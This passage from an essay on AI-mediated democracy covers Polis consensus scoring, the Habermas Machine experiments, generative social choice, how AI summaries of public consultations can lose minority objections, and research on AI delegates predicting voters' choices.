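Participation could also affect whether governments act on the results. Peixoto argues that, other things being equal, a result is harder to ignore when more people take part. Yet Iceland's parliament shelved a draft constitution that two-thirds of referendum voters had supported, and record attendance in 2002 did not protect Porto Alegre's projects. The popularity of Porto Alegre's process did lead the opposition to promise in 2004 to keep it, but seems to have protected the meetings better than the funding.

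A lack of uptake is therefore more likely to have come first in Porto Alegre, but it did not cause a lasting collapse in attendance. The online platforms may have lost people faster because their users had less reason to stay. A resident who has spent years in a neighbourhood association has friends and a reputation there, while someone who voted twice on a website can easily forget about it.

### What fifteen cases can support

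The failures may need no special explanation, since many reforms fade when their sponsors leave, whatever tools they use. If two-thirds of all ambitious reforms fall short, we would expect ten of the fifteen projects in the table to do so even if technology made no difference, and about eleven did. Nobody has a reliable figure for the general failure rate, so the table cannot show that techno-governance fails unusually often.

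The sample is also far from random, since most of these projects are famous. The judgements in the table were made knowing how each project ended, which makes it easier to see weak uptake in the failures. The cases differ greatly in size, and nine people sharing a kitchen can check one another's work in a way that a million residents cannot.

A small sample can still refute claims that something always happens. Porto Alegre shows that a process can serve poor residents despite low turnout. Estonia shows that a system with heavy legibility demands can last, and Iceland shows that a proposal with wide public support may still not be adopted. But a sample this small cannot show how much each cause matters. To test whether building what participants chose helps a process last, researchers could take every Brazilian city that adopted participatory budgeting in the 1990s, record how many of the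 chosen works each one built in its first few years, and see whether the cities that built more kept their participants for longer.

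## How do AI systems turn many opinions into a shared statement?

At a budget meeting in Porto Alegre, a resident could explain why her street needed a sewer before the next street did. Most of the other systems in this history gave people no way to explain their views. Ross Perot's viewers would have picked from a list, Stafford Beer's dials showed only pleasure or displeasure, and DAO members vote for or against. Reading what thousands of people write takes more staff than most organisers can afford, and answering them takes even more. Language models can do both cheaply, which is the best reason to expect AI-mediated decisions to go better than earlier attempts.

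### What reading used to cost

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year. One that draws 30,000 responses occupies 25 analysts for three months, according to *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, part of a 2026 OECD review. Each analyst therefore handles 400 responses a month. In 2019, a French national consultation, the Grand Débat, drew 1.9 million online submissions. At the British rate, one analyst would need almost 400 years to get through them, so the French used AI software to sort them into groups.

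A British government team has since built Consult, a tool that finds the themes in consultation responses. In 2025 it tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Consult sped up the work, but analysts wanted more control over some steps. According to the OECD, using it for every consultation would save an estimated £20 million and 75,000 hours a year. That works out at £267 an hour, far more than an analyst is paid. It would be a reasonable daily rate, so the estimate was probably meant to be 75,000 days.

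AI's ability to answer residents quickly could matter as much as its ability to read their proposals quickly. In Madrid, people who wanted fines for dog owners split their support among many versions of the same proposal. A 2021 experiment on the city's platform used older language software to point users to proposals that matched their interests, group users with similar interests and summarise comments. Users felt less overloaded and interacted more, although the summaries needed further work. A current model could also immediately tell a resident who proposes an airport in the next town that Madrid has no power to build one there.

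### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democratic reforms struggle to achieve three goals at once. They want many people to take part, they want those people to think carefully about the issue, and they want everyone's view to count equally. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, use this trilemma to explain what AI could add:

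| Method | Participation | Deliberation | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass vote | High | Low | High |
| Open online forum | High | Possible | Low, because organised groups can dominate |
| Citizens' assembly or deliberative poll | Low | High | High |

Much of the difficulty in combining many opinions is the time it takes to hear them. If a million people spoke in turn for five minutes each, a meeting that ran eight hours a day would last about 28 years. Ovadya (2023), in *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems*, describes the alternative as communication in parallel, where everyone responds at once, everyone evaluates some of the responses, and software works out which ones best represent the group.

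AI mediation may ease the trilemma because a model can read every contribution without making anyone wait for a turn, and a program can give each person's view the same weight. This removes the limit on how many people an organiser can include, but it does not give people a reason to take part, which most of the online platforms lacked.

### How Polis finds agreement between groups

Polis, the software that vTaiwan used, handles text without having to understand it. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on statements by others. They cannot reply to one another. The software records the votes in a table, with one row for each person and one column for each statement. Suppose a town is discussing its main street:

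| | Close the street to cars | Keep all the parking | Plant more trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Carla | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Polis turns this table into a map on which people who vote alike appear close together. Each statement adds a dimension, so three statements make each person a point in three-dimensional space, and 300 statements make 300 dimensions. Polis uses a standard technique called principal component analysis to find the two directions in which people differ most, and draws the map along those. Here, cars and parking would separate Ana and Ben from Carla and Dev, while trees would make little difference. A second program then divides the points into a few opinion groups. The groups come entirely from the votes, so nobody has to say which party or neighbourhood they belong to.

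Polis then looks for statements that all the groups support. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

(number who agree + 1) ÷ (number who voted + 2)

The extra votes keep small samples from looking too certain. If only one person in a group has voted on a statement and agreed with it, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 1. Polis multiplies all the groups' estimates together to get a score called group-informed consensus.

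Suppose there is one group of 100 people and another of 20, and everybody votes on two statements:

| | Agree in group of 100 | Agree in group of 20 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street every day | 80 | 10 | 90 | 81/102 × 11/22 ≈ 0.40 |
| Close the street on Sundays | 60 | 15 | 75 | 61/102 × 16/22 ≈ 0.43 |

Closing the street on Sundays wins, although 15 fewer people support it. Multiplication gives the group of 20 as much influence on the score as the group of 100, and it nearly gives each group a veto. A statement backed by all 100 people in the large group and opposed by all 20 in the small group would score only 0.045.

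This is a sensible way to look for a rule that taxi drivers and Uber passengers can both accept, but not to decide a question on which they disagree, because a small group could block a large majority. The result also depends on who takes part, since 20 people who organise to vote alike may form a group of their own.

Ovadya warns that a single round of such a process collects "gut opinions, not considered judgments" and recommends using it to support citizens' assemblies, which have time and experts. Polis is also limited to statements that participants have written. If nobody proposes closing the street on Sundays, Polis cannot show that both groups would accept it.

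### The Habermas Machine, step by step

A language model can write the shared statement. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for this called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes how it works with groups of about five people.

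Suppose the question is whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each participant spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model then predicts from each participant's opinion how that person would rank the drafts. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and shows the participants the drafts that do best.

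The participants then rank the statements themselves in a real election. Each participant privately writes a criticism of the winning statement, and the first model uses these criticisms to write revised statements. The participants rank the revisions too, then choose between the best original and the best revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Suppose five people rank three statements:

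| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Lower it to 16 | Lower it for local elections | Keep it at 18 |
| Two | Keep it at 18 | Lower it for local elections | Lower it to 16 |
| One | Lower it for local elections | Lower it to 16 | Keep it at 18 |

Three of the five prefer the local-elections statement to lowering the age for all elections, and a different three prefer it to keeping the age at 18. That statement therefore wins, though it is only one person's first choice. When no statement beats each of the others one-on-one, the method compares chains of these wins. It also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

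However, a compromise does not always win. If the fifth person ranked lowering the age to 16 first, that statement would beat both others by three to two. A compromise wins only if at least one member of the majority prefers it to their own side's statement, so the result depends heavily on how well the model writes.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in Britain across several experiments. The virtual assembly had only 200 members, although the OECD describes all 5,734 people as part of it.

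The comparison with human mediators involved 439 people in 75 groups. One randomly chosen member of each group received some training, wrote a statement for the others, and earned a generous bonus if the group preferred it. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 percent longer, but participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

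The machine did modestly better than mediators who were not professionals and did not get to revise their statements after criticism. But it took seconds and they took several minutes, so it would have been useful even if its statements had only been as good as theirs.

In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the machine used only some of them. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that reflected the criticisms.

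The process also changed some minds. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of the question, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five split three to two, one person joining the majority widens the gap from 20 points to 60, so the average increase is roughly equivalent to one person doing so in every fifth group. The gap did not change when people only read and rated one another's opinions.

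Views converged to a similar degree in the rounds that the human mediator won, so the benefit may come from having any mediator, human or AI, who consults people privately and proposes a common text. That weakens the claim that AI is especially good at producing agreement, but it strengthens the argument for AI on cost, since few groups can hire a human mediator.

The first drafts gave the minority's opinions a weight of 29 percent, the same as its average share of the group. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 36 percent. Participants still moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

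The virtual assembly, a representative sample of the British population, met online for three one-hour sessions in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no experts or fact-finding stage, so members reached this agreement after learning only each other's opinions.

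### Did the participants deliberate?

Later critics have mostly questioned what these experiments measured. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) accepts the result but argues that it has two possible explanations. The participants may have considered one another's reasons and worked their way to common ground, or the machine may have found wording that nobody minded. The rankings would look similar either way. The paper proposes testing for the difference with a measure like the Deliberative Reason Index, which checks whether people who share reasons also reach the same conclusions.

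The participants' reports are consistent with both explanations. In 30 percent of rounds they said their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 60 percent they said it had not changed. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had written themselves. The machine may have helped some of them by putting their existing opinion into better words, without changing their minds.

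Another objection is that agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a critic named Volpe argues Habermas himself never wanted discussions arranged to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because it describes the dispute fairly. This is possible, but the researchers trained the machine to win endorsement, so it will record a disagreement only if the participants like statements that do so.

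A more practical concern is whether people will take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if it was run with AI. They were judging the idea without having seen any results, so experience might change their minds. But an organiser has to persuade people to come before they have that experience.

### What practical use still needs

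Tessler and colleagues, who developed the machine, acknowledge that it is far from practical use. In their 2026 paper, they say it should supply proposals for people to discuss, not make binding policy.

One concern is the model that predicts rankings, because its predictions serve as the votes in the simulated election. If it misreads people who write in a dialect or struggle to express themselves, their votes count for less. One remedy is to show participants the predictions and let them correct mistakes. The developers also did nothing to make sure the draft statements covered the full range of opinion in the group. *Habermolt* (2026), a later system in which AI agents take part for their users, lets an agent add its own statement when an important position is missing.

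Nobody yet knows how well the method works with large groups. A model can now take in thousands of opinions, but the statement it produces might be too bland to be useful, and people would find it hard to check whether it reflected what everyone had written. Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would be split into 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements in groups of ten, and combine the ten results into a final statement. Residents could inspect all 111 statements.

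Combining opinions in layers can shrink a minority in a way that a single count does not. If 30 percent of the residents opposed a plan and were spread at random, they would be a majority at only about five of the 100 tables. If each table's statement reported only its majority view, the first round would reduce the opposition from 30 percent of the people to about 5 percent of the tables. The machine does include minority views, so the real loss should be smaller, but a view could be dropped in any of three rounds of drafting instead of only one.

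The experiments also relied on people saying what they really thought. Participants had little reason not to, because nothing depended on the outcome. If a statement were going to influence a law, some people might exaggerate their opinions to pull the compromise in their direction, and those who used the system repeatedly might learn how to do this effectively. The researchers also removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments, which a government cannot always do.

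### Several statements instead of one

Some disagreements have no honest compromise, and a single statement can hide that. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead has a language model write a short list of statements that may contradict one another. The paper uses social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, to prove that the list represents people in proportion to their numbers, provided the model performs its task perfectly.

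Suppose 100 people are to be represented by five statements, so each statement stands for 20 people. The process runs as follows:

1. The model writes the statement that would get the highest possible rating from its 20th most enthusiastic supporter.
2. The 20 people who like that statement best are assigned to it and leave the pool.
3. The model does the same for the remaining 80 people, then for 60, 40 and 20.

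The resulting guarantee is called balanced justified representation. When *n* people are each assigned one of *k* statements, no group of at least *n*/*k* people can all rate their assigned statements below a given level if they would all rate the same other statement at that level or higher.

To prove this, suppose such a group of 20 existed, and all of them would rate some unwritten statement "excellent" but were assigned to statements they rated lower. Just before the first of them left the pool, all 20 were still in it, so the model could have written a statement with 20 "excellent" ratings. It always writes the best statement available, so the one it wrote must also have had at least 20 such ratings. The 20 people assigned to that statement, including the first to leave, would therefore all have rated it "excellent", which contradicts the assumption.

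This guarantee is strong in one respect, because it covers every statement anyone could write, but it is weak in others. A group of 19 has no claim, however unhappy it is. A group of 20 loses its claim if just one member is assigned to a statement they find excellent, even if the other 19 dislike theirs. The guarantee also concerns only how well the list describes opinions, not whether those opinions are well informed or what anyone should do about them.

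The researchers tried the process on abortion policy in August 2024. A hundred Americans answered questions in their own words, typically spending 26 minutes, and the process produced five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and the fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but favored allowing it in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. In this second group, 84 people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented.

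Most of this result may come from the language model rather than the voting theory. When the researchers simply gave the same model all the answers and asked for five statements, 78 people felt excellently or exceptionally represented. The theory helped more with groups that had been left out. The largest group with a shared complaint had nine members for the simple list and five for the list from the full process. Both groups were well short of the 20 members needed to violate the guarantee, though the researchers could check only the ten statements that people had rated.

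Real models make mistakes, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, prove a looser version that weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. They also limit the total number of words, so that a view held by nine people out of ten gets nine-tenths of the space. In one test, they summarised suggestions from 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, in 164 words, or four words per person. Their system beat four simpler methods in this and three other tests, but a language model scored the results because the participants were unavailable.

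Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard for important decisions. After the model has written its list, participants would vote on one another's statements. The organisers would adopt the list only if none of those statements revealed a group with a valid complaint. People would make the final check, but they would have to come back to vote a second time.

### What governments use so far

Public bodies mostly use AI for simpler jobs than writing shared statements. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* reviews 50 cases from 22 countries. A brief on the same cases by a German foundation, Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), counts them by use:

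| Use | Cases |
|---|---|
| Sorting and summarising what people wrote | 15 |
| Chatbots that help people find their way | 9 |
| Translation | 8 |
| Running discussions | 4 |
| Five other uses, such as moderation and transcription | 14 |

The OECD found the 50 cases through desk research and says they do not represent AI use in general. Most were pilots or one-off projects, often by local governments. Still, 32 involved sorting, chatbots or translation, and only four involved running discussions.

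AI that helps run a discussion may not write the group's statement. In 2021 Chile's Senate held a three-day online discussion of pensions and health care with 514 people. The software divided up speaking time and prompted quiet members to talk. In Deschutes County, Oregon, an assembly of 30 people met over two weekends in late 2024 to discuss youth homelessness. AI tools transcribed and analysed the discussions for the human facilitators, and the assembly made 23 recommendations, each with more than 77 percent approval.

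The largest Polis consultation in the review took place in Finland in 2024. Sitra, an innovation fund, asked the public about a range of policy issues, and more than 18,000 people took part. That is many times the size of any citizens' assembly, but only about 0.3 percent of the population, a smaller share than Porto Alegre's meetings drew at their peak. The participants were also volunteers, not a random sample. In 2022, Austria combined a citizens' assembly with Polis, using it to collect comments from about 6,000 people on the climate assembly's draft recommendations.

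These tools save time mainly for governments. The city of Cambridge in England estimates that an AI tool halved the time its staff needed to analyse residents' comments on a design code in 2024. Residents still had to write the comments and hope that the city would act on them. In an OECD survey from 2023, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation, a lower share than in 2021. The OECD's review concludes that AI cannot fix the weak connection between consultations and decisions.

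## What is lost when AI summarises a public?

Earlier systems made people fit their views to a form before anyone counted them. When a language model reads the answers, a resident can use her own words and no longer has to make herself legible in James C. Scott's sense. But an official with thousands of comments still needs categories to act on, and software now creates them after people have written. The demand for legibility therefore remains, but AI moves it to a later step.

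Summarising public comments does less permanent damage than the Prussian foresters did when they cut down the old forest, because a council still has the original comments and can sort them again. The loss becomes permanent only if nobody goes back to them.

### Thirty comments in a thousand

Suppose a town plans to close its main street to cars and receives 1,000 comments. Thirty point out that fire engines have no other way to reach a care home. The council has asked for a summary with ten themes.

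Some of the loss happens before any software runs. If the council advertises only online, few people in the care home will hear of the plan, and the council may receive three such comments instead of thirty. If the council asks "What would you like to see on the new pedestrian street?", people will write about benches and trees.

Residents may also get a model to write for them. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of comments on proposed US regulations, found that 5.8 percent of people's claims drew on experience, compared with 0.8 percent of models' claims. Procedural claims made up 16 percent of people's claims and 60 percent of models'. A model can also change a comment when it edits one. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that revised essays on self-driving cars added both positive and negative language, and in one example the model removed the drawbacks altogether.

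DSIT's *Consult*, a description of the British government's tool, says that the software next merges similar topics and rewrites in neutral terms any that express agreement or disagreement. "Closing the street would cut off the care home" might become "emergency access". The tool analyses agreement separately, so the opposition can still appear in the data, but a councillor could not learn from the label that anyone is in danger.

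The limit of ten themes does more harm. Suppose the comments cover 25 topics and each of the ten largest has more than 40 comments. The 30 comments about fire engines can then be included only as part of a larger theme. If the software groups them with 120 comments about taxis and delivery vans under "vehicle access", they make up a fifth of that theme, and a one-sentence summary of it will probably be about deliveries.

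Ranking themes by size then pushes the objection further down, although it would be just as serious if only one person had raised it. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) similarly notes that people choose whether to answer a consultation, so how often a theme appears does not measure public opinion, and a common theme need not matter more to the decision.

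Officials can still ignore objections when they write the final version. *Lost in Translation* (2025) reports that Colombia's government published its final plan for AI six days after a consultation closed. The government said citizens' feedback had improved the plan, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content.

People working without AI could also miss the thirty comments. The British transport department's guidance recommends building the list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. A random sample of 100 would contain three of the thirty on average, but it has an 18 percent chance of containing one or none, and an analyst might not make a theme out of a single comment. Software can read all 1,000 responses, so it doesn't need to build the list from a sample.

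### How well summaries represent minorities

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured what is lost when 18 language models summarise people's opinions. The researchers had 4,500 Americans write an opinion and rate a summary of other people's opinions on the same question, partly on how well it represented their own view. They then trained a small model to predict such ratings. To test how well summaries represent people with minority views, they collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes life, and asked each person whether their view differed from most Americans'.

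People who said yes got lower scores for representation, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. When software picked out the most unusual opinions instead, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the gaps are not just due to chance. On the human raters' five-point scale, 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point, and 0.02 to 0.04 is between a sixth and a third of a point.

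Some of this loss is harmless. A summary of 1,000 views can reasonably leave out one of the unusual opinions, which came from a person who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. Any short summary will fit common opinions better than rare ones, and the study did not compare the models with human summarisers. Its scores are predictions, and they correlated only moderately with real ratings (about 0.48).

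Average scores can also hide a serious omission. If a summary left out the fire engines and the scores of those thirty comments fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the average for all 1,000 would fall by only 0.012, a sixth of the 0.072 gap between the best and worst of the 18 models.

A comment's position can also affect how well a summary represents it. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates of the European Parliament. Another model then tried to reconstruct what each speaker had said from the summary, and the researchers compared the result with the original speech. Most of the models represented people who spoke in the middle of a debate less accurately, and two small models often left them out entirely. The effect was weakest in GPT-5. The summaries also represented speakers of languages other than English less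 well, even when the models worked from official translations, and represented left-of-centre parties better than others.

The evidence that AI softens what people say is mixed. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the models changed the framing of a text in about 15 percent of summaries, and one did so in 34.5 percent. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which weakened praise. These were small or old models. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that summaries of news articles mostly reduced negative emotion but sometimes increased it, usually by dropping the hedges and context around a criticism. A summary could therefore make a resident who wrote that fire engines "might struggle" sound calmer or more alarmed than she was.

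### Four models, four sets of themes

The choice of model also affects which themes officials see. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. All four identified whether a comment supported the rule with 93 to 96 percent accuracy. But when they could name a comment's main argument freely, they agreed on it for only 18 comments, or 1.4 percent.

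That figure overstates the problem, since people naming themes freely would often choose different ones too. One shop worker wrote that the rule would make fresh food spoil on the shelf. The models' labels for this comment included "small store burden" and "inventory waste". Both are fair, but they would lead an official to different remedies, such as an exemption for small shops or a lower stock requirement for fresh food.

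When the researchers supplied a list of 17 categories written by experts, all four models agreed on 29.9 percent of comments. Their accuracy on themes, measured against human labels, ranged from 41 to 70 percent. Najera and colleagues argue that the list hides disagreement without resolving it, because many comments make several arguments and the models had to pick one. Changing the model made more difference than rewording the instructions. This was a single, fairly technical consultation, but it shows that a high score for detecting support or opposition is weak evidence that the themes are right.

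### Comparisons with human analysts

People and models often group comments in similar ways. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compared how GPT-5 and human analysts grouped 903 survey answers, using a measure on which 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Agreement was 0.68 among the analysts, 0.61 between the analysts and the model, and 0.76 between the model's repeated runs.

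The differences matter more for rare views. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), the model produced fewer, larger themes than a human analyst, who kept more small ones. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), researchers found nine themes in a set of health interviews. Two versions of GPT-4o, an older model, found six each, and both missed a third of the researchers' themes. The researchers' themes focused more on distress and personal circumstances, while the models' themes focused more on systems and procedures.

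British departments have run much larger tests. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people checked 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. An exact match between two sets of themes scores 1. If a reviewer assigns themes A, B and C and the tool, Consult, assigns only A and B, the score is 0.8. Consult averaged 0.816 against a reviewer, while two reviewers averaged 0.710 against each other. *Consult Evaluation* concludes that the tool is at least as good as a human process.

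But the reviewers started from Consult's themes and changed the ones they thought wrong. Suppose two editors each make two changes to the same draft, all in different places. Each version differs from the draft in two places, but the versions differ from each other in four. Reviewers would therefore tend to agree with Consult more than with one another, even if its themes were mediocre.

The transport department tested its own tool, CAT, both ways:

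| Task | People worked independently | People saw the tool's output first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the tool found | About 75% | 90% |
| Match in assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The two columns cover different consultations, so seeing the output may not explain the whole gap between them. The independent results are the better guide to what the tool can do alone. They are respectable, but the tool missed one theme in four.

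The Consult evaluation could also have missed an objection like the one about the fire engines. Its test of whether themes kept their rank left out any theme with fewer than 5 percent of responses, so it would have excluded an objection raised in thirty of a thousand comments, or 3 percent. Reviewers marked 4.5 percent of responses "none of the above", and the evaluation presents this as reassurance that the list was not missing a common theme. But 4.5 percent of the comments in the town's consultation would be 45, enough to include all thirty about the fire engines.

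*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* warns that models trained to summarise formal writing may overlook informal comments from marginalised groups. However, Consult did equally well for people with and without a disability, and the transport department found no systematic difference between the demographic groups it could observe. Neither result rules out the problem, because people within each group write in many different ways.

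### Where Lazar and Manuali would use language models

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions. People with conflicting interests have to live together afterwards, so the losers need a reason to accept the result. The procedure must therefore be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote qualifies because the losers can check the count, but a consensus statement written by a model does not. There is no fixed rule to inspect, another run might produce a different statement, and somebody may have manipulated the model.

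They see a larger role for models in what they call the informal public sphere, where people look for information, argue and hold leaders to account. A model could translate a proposal, explain it to someone who struggles with official language, or help moderate an online discussion.

Summaries of consultations fall between the two. Lazar and Manuali think such summaries could make governments more responsive if they don't omit too much, favour one side or invent things. Their survey of the research dates from mid-2024, so their doubts about how well models handle long texts are partly out of date, but their argument about the losers doesn't depend on those doubts. If the councillors read only the ten themes, the summary becomes part of the formal decision, and the thirty residents have no way to check how they lost.

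Lazar and Manuali accept that officials and facilitators also select from and distort what the public says, but they hold software to a higher standard for three main reasons. People can be held responsible for their mistakes, the biases of different people tend to cancel out, and a single model can repeat its bias across a vast number of cases.

The third reason is the strongest because GPT-5 agreed with itself more than the human analysts agreed with one another, and that consistency is a drawback if the model keeps missing the same kind of comment. The second is weaker because officials in one department have the same training, instructions and minister, so they may share the same biases. A named official can take responsibility for an AI summary as easily as for a colleague's by signing it off, but the signature means little unless the official has read some of the comments.

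*Democracy as a scaled collective intelligence process* (Parent, 2026) also argues that generative AI should be kept out of the decision itself. It reverses Scott's meaning of "legibility", using the word to mean that citizens should be able to understand how a decision gets made. The ten themes make residents legible to the council without showing residents how the council reasons.

### Safeguards and how to test them

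*Democracy's Compression Problem*, Noveck's August 2026 essay for Reboot Democracy, argues that every compression determines what an institution learns. It calls for AI summaries that stay faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, link to the evidence, let the people they represent contest them, and connect to real decisions.

Links from each claim to its source comments are the easiest of these to provide. They protect well against invented claims, since a councillor can open "vehicle access" and read all 150 comments. They don't reveal omissions, because a missing claim has no link. To reveal those, each comment must also link to the claims drawn from it, so that a resident can check how hers was used and officials can read the comments that weren't linked to any claim. In the Consult evaluation, only the human reviewers could choose "none of the above". Without them, nobody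 would have collected the unmatched comments in one place.

A small town may not need any of this, because one person working at the reviewers' median speed of 19 seconds per response could check 1,000 comments in a little over five hours. Checking 100,000 would take more than 500 hours, so officials would have to choose which ones to read.

Najera and colleagues suggest running several models and having people read the comments on which the models disagree. In their data, people would have had to read 883 of the 1,260 comments, even with the experts' list. Reading only those on which the models found three or more themes, or disagreed about support, would have cut the number to 266. But this method would miss an objection that every model filed under "vehicle access".

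Reporting rare or dissenting views separately deals with the problem more directly. CAT produces a list of rare themes, called "golden insights", alongside the main ones. Somebody who knows the subject still has to read the list, because a fire officer would spot the care home at once and a software engineer might not. Somebody also has to reply to the views on the list. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested AI-written counterarguments in small groups with junior members. When the group ignored the counterarguments, the juniors felt there was less room for their own concerns.

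A right to contest the summary would let the thirty residents object before the council votes. They would have to come back and read it, which few users of the online platforms would have done, and someone who didn't write the summary would have to rule on the complaint. But one persistent resident might be enough, because the council can check whether the objection is true.

Telling the model to be fair is the least promising remedy. Cunningham and colleagues instructed their models to "give equal attention to all speakers", but this made no significant difference to the bias against speakers in the middle of a debate. Splitting the work into three steps reduced this bias in all five models. The model first summarised each speech under fixed headings, such as issue, position and proposal, then combined the material under each heading, and then wrote the final summary. However, the gaps between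 languages and parties remained.

The same kind of experiment could test the other safeguards. Researchers could take 1,000 real comments on a road closure, add thirty about the fire engines, and check whether the objection reaches the list of themes, the summary and the final draft. They would repeat this with different models and with both formal and informal comments, and give the same material to human analysts. They would then ask officials who had read only the summary what might go wrong with the plan. If the officials mentioned the care home in 90 of 100 trials with the software and 70 with the analysts, the council should use the software but still have someone look for objections it missed.

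## Can AI delegates stand in for people who do not take part?

Summaries can only represent people who write in, and most people never do. AI delegates are meant to vote or argue on an absent person's behalf. Models now predict many individual choices correctly, but a small error that always favours the same side can reverse a close vote. Researchers have also tested the models almost entirely on people who already take part.

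### From active friends to digital twins

The idea of standing in for absent voters is older than language models. *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 1* (Rodriguez and Pepe, 2009) describes "dynamically distributed democracy", which Rodriguez and another colleague proposed in 2004. Absent citizens' votes would pass through their social networks to people who were taking part, so any active group could simulate the decisions of the whole population. Rodriguez and Pepe thought this could remove the need for elected representatives. The method would work only if active people resembled the absent friends they stood in for.

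In 2018 the researcher César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which each citizen would train a software agent, often called a digital twin, on their own preferences. The twin could vote on individual policies, whereas elections make people choose between bundles of them. A voter who likes one party's health plan and another's tax plan has to give up one of them in an election, but her twin could support both.

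Hidalgo's proposal differs from having a single AI politician represent everyone, an idea that has done badly with voters. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports that a candidate called AI Mayor in Tama City, near Tokyo, won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

Current systems differ in how much of the decision they leave to the person. An assistant gives information or advice to someone who still votes. A delegate votes unless its owner overrules it. A simulation predicts people's answers so that nobody has to ask them.

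Assistants are the safest kind of AI delegate because voters can ignore bad advice, but an assistant's errors can still add up across many voters. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared a language model's advice to German voters with that of an expert model. The language model was much more likely than the expert model to recommend the radical-right AfD, and it rarely recommended Die Linke or the BSW. People who ask for advice because they know little about the parties are the least likely to notice such a bias.

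### How well models predict people

The 2024 study by Gudiño and colleagues was an early test of digital twins. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained six language models on half of the volunteers and tested them on the other half. For each person in the second half, the models received facts such as age, education and political leaning, but none of that person's choices.

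The best model predicted 76.7 percent of the choices, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The researchers also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people always prefer their own candidate's policies. When left-wing volunteers chose between one of Lula's proposals and one that was not his, the rule was right 71 percent of the time and every model at least 80 percent. The models also predicted 65 to 77 percent of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction, so they had learned something beyond party loyalty.

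All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and more accurate for people with a college education than for those without. Some answers also changed when the two proposals swapped places. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for use in such a system.

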